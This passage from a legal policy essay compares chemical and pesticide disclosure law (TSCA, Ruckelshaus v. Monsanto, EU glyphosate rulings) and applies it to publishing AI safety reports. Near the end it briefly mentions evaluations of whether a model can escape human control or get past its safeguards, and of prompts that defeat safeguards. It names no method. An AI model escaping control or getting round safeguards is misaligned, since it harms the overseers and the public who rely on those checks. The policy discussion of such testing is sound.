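A lapsed confidentiality claim doesn't guarantee publication. Edwards held that the act generally permits EPA to release non-confidential information without requiring it to do so until someone asks. EPA posts lists of claims that are about to expire, so researchers can see when to file a request.

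Researchers can request only studies that EPA already has. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA has delayed until May 2027 a rule requiring companies to report health and safety information on certain chemicals.

Another dispute concerns the notices that companies file before making a new chemical. Five groups sued EPA in 2020, complaining that its public files were incomplete or too heavily redacted. The Hill reported that Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal trial court in Washington ruled that EPA must publish the non-confidential parts of each notice within five days. In December 2025 the court had already ordered EPA to give the groups 84 unredacted notices, under a protective order limiting who could read them. Bergeson (2026), in *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy*, objected that the companies had no part in negotiating the protective order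 and that many probably didn't know of the case. The chemical maker Arkema sued in March 2026 to protect its notices, and the court moved EPA's deadline to May 22, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026).

### Inhance and the edge of the definition

Inhance, a Texas company, treats plastic containers with fluorine so that fuel and pesticides don't seep through the walls. The treatment can leave traces of PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, in the plastic. In January 2023 two groups requested EPA's records on this, and a year later they sued. The Center for Environmental Health (2024) and its co-plaintiff argued that section 14 required EPA to release some of the material.

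EPA asked Inhance to justify its claims for 262 documents. In February 2025, EPA agreed to protect the company's process, testing procedures and customers' names, but decided to release about 217 records in full or in part. Most contained test results, from which EPA thought competitors would learn little. Inhance sued that April. Under section 14, a suit by the company automatically stops release until the court rules, so Inhance didn't need to seek an injunction, as Waymo did in California. The company asked for judgment without a trial in the autumn of 2025, according to Inside TSCA's *Court Faces Complex Suit Over Inhance's Bid To Preserve TSCA CBI Claim* (2025). No ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026, almost four years after the request.

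Inhance Technologies (2025) told the court that its tests were not health or safety studies because they measured how much PFAS was in the containers, not what PFAS does to people. Edwards's opinion gives that argument some support, since he tied the definition of such studies to the evaluation of effects. But the definition also covers studies of workplace exposure and tests performed under the act, and assessing the danger of a container requires knowing how much of the chemical it holds. According to Inhance, EPA relied only on the lack of competitive harm, not on the definition.

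An AI developer could argue, along the same lines as Inhance, that a test of how often a model helps someone write malicious code measures the product and doesn't study harm to anyone. A law that covered only studies of "effects" would probably lead to years of litigation over whether such tests count.

### The pesticide law and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

Before selling a pesticide, a company must submit safety tests to EPA and register the product. *7 USC 136h* generally protects trade secrets and requires EPA to notify a company by certified mail before releasing anything the company believes is protected. In 1978 Congress gave the public access to the aims, methods and results of tests on registered pesticides, and to information on their effects on any organism and their behavior in the environment.

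EPA must keep manufacturing and quality-control processes secret, along with details of ingredients other than the active one, unless it finds that release is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It also may not knowingly give the data to companies that sell pesticides abroad. This restriction addresses one of the industry's worries, that a foreign regulator might accept a rival's application based on an American company's tests.

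Monsanto challenged the 1978 amendments under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. The trial court found the disclosure rule unconstitutional and barred EPA from using it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) set that order aside. The justices agreed that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets, and that publishing a trade secret destroys its value. But publication would be a taking only if Monsanto had a reasonable expectation of secrecy, which the court judged by the law in force when the company submitted each study.

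| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA could not disclose data marked as trade secrets | Yes, for actual trade secrets |
| From October 1, 1978 | EPA could disclose safety data | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew that EPA could publish its tests and chose to submit them anyway in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in part, arguing that publishing pre-1972 data would also be a taking. Even for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could not stop publication and could only sue the government for compensation afterward.

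The court also said the government doesn't have to compensate a company for sales it loses when publication reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects. Those sales are lost because the product is worth less to customers, not because a rival has learned the company's secret. An AI developer embarrassed by the release of its incident report would be in the same position.

### Advance notice in an AI law

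A legislature that wants to publish AI safety reports should therefore put the rule in the statute before developers file them, because applying it to reports already on file is riskier. California doesn't forbid officials to publish incident reports, so its exemption is a weaker promise than the one Monsanto relied on between 1972 and 1978. A developer would have a better claim over the internal-use summaries, which the state must guard more closely. In either case, the developer would have to show that the published passage was a trade secret, and the date of an accident is not a trade secret.

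Notice alone may not be enough. Monsanto received a registration in return for its data, while frontier developers in California and New York don't need a license to sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for a share of the crop. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients of each cigarette brand public, even though the law had given manufacturers notice.

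A test of whether a model's safeguards work, however, is more like Monsanto's toxicity data than like a list of ingredients, which is close to a recipe. Legislators would have the strongest legal position if they made publication a condition of something developers want from the government, such as a contract or a formal certification.

### Emissions and the glyphosate studies in Europe

EU law has a similar effect through its public-interest test. Under Regulation 1049/2001, a requester normally has to prove an overriding public interest to obtain documents withheld to protect a company's commercial interests. But under a 2006 regulation that applies the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, EU institutions must treat that overriding interest as established if the information relates to "emissions into the environment". This rule doesn't cover investigations, particularly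 those into possible breaches of EU law.

Two cases about glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller, tested the rule. Anthony Tweedale asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for two toxicity studies that had helped set the amount a person can safely consume each day. Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament asked for the methods, results and discussion sections of unpublished cancer studies. EFSA refused Tweedale and gave the members of parliament only raw data and tables of findings, citing the commercial interests of the companies that owned the studies.

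The General Court annulled both refusals in March 2019, in *Tweedale v EFSA* and *Hautala and Others v EFSA*. Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so its release is a foreseeable result of normal use. The court held that information about emissions includes information about their effects, because the public needs to understand how a release could harm people or the environment. EFSA objected that laboratory studies don't measure real releases, but the judges thought the purpose of the studies mattered more than the conditions in which they were done. The ruling came more than four years after Tweedale went to court in 2014.

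The rule has limits. In an earlier glyphosate case, environmental groups requested details of the substance's impurities and the composition of products containing it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a direct link to emissions was not enough to require disclosure, and the General Court rejected the groups' claim in 2018. As under the American statutes, the manufacturing details stayed secret but the evidence of harm became available.

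Harm from an AI model isn't an emission, so this rule won't give the public access to the reports that developers send to the AI Office. But EU legislators could write a similar rule that deems there to be an overriding public interest in disclosing certain safety data, such as how often a model's safeguards fail. Requesters would then not have to prove a specific public need for the data, which the journalist who requested X's risk report was expected to do.

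### Publication by default at the food safety authority

While those cases were pending, more than a million people signed a petition calling for a ban on glyphosate and for regulators to rely on published studies. The EU responded with Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 27, 2021. EFSA now publishes the studies supporting an application once it accepts the application as valid, without waiting for a request.

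Applicants submit a full version and a public version with proposed redactions. EFSA posts the public version first and normally decides within ten weeks whether the redactions are justified. A company can ask for secrecy only for listed kinds of information, mainly its production process, its commercial links, its sourcing and business strategy, and the exact composition of the product. The company must show that release could harm it significantly, and it can't conceal process or composition details relevant to safety.

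Companies must also notify EFSA of studies before starting them. If a company leaves a notified study out of its application without a good reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid. This prevents companies from running several tests and submitting only the favorable ones. Neither the AI Act's code nor the American state laws create a register of planned studies, so even if an AI regulator published every report it received, the public could still miss unfavorable tests that companies did not submit.

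### Defining safety information for AI

Legislators could define AI safety information by what a test examines, as Congress did for chemicals. The definition might cover any evaluation of whether a model can help cause listed harms, escape human control or get past its safeguards, along with the results and underlying data. It should list incident reports separately, since an account of an accident isn't a study. It should also cover measurements of a model's behavior, so that developers can't make Inhance's argument.

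The boundary would still be less clear for AI tests than for a toxicity study. Laboratories test chemicals by internationally agreed methods, and a chemical stays the same from year to year. AI developers use different tests and update their models often. A high score on a biology test may be both a warning and a selling point. Pesticides raise the same difficulty because customers buy them for their power to kill, but Congress still opened information on their effects on "any organism" to the public.

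The greater difference from chemical studies, as from drug trials, is that some AI results would help attackers. An AI law would therefore need exemptions that chemical laws lack.

| Information | Treatment in an AI law | Closest rule for chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code, training methods | Secret | Manufacturing processes stay secret |
| Prompts or steps that defeat safeguards | Secret until fixed, then reviewed | None |
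| Questions in a test still in use | Secret until the test is retired | None |
| Customers' names | Usually secret | Customer information stays secret |
| Model, date, evaluator, type of test, failure rate | Public | Results of health studies are open |
| Developer's reasons for judging the model safe | Public, with technical secrets removed | The evaluation in a health study is open |

Developers would try to fit as much as possible into the secret categories, so the law would have to require someone to check their claims. Ten years is too long for most AI secrets. A two-year limit with renewals would suit the industry's pace better, provided that secrecy didn't continue, as it does at EPA, when the regulator failed to act on time.

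The law would also have to specify which models it covers. If it opened only studies of models on sale, it would exclude models that developers use internally, which are the subject of California's confidential summaries. TSCA covers chemicals that require advance notice to EPA, even if nobody sells them yet. An AI law could similarly cover any model whose risks a developer must report to the government.
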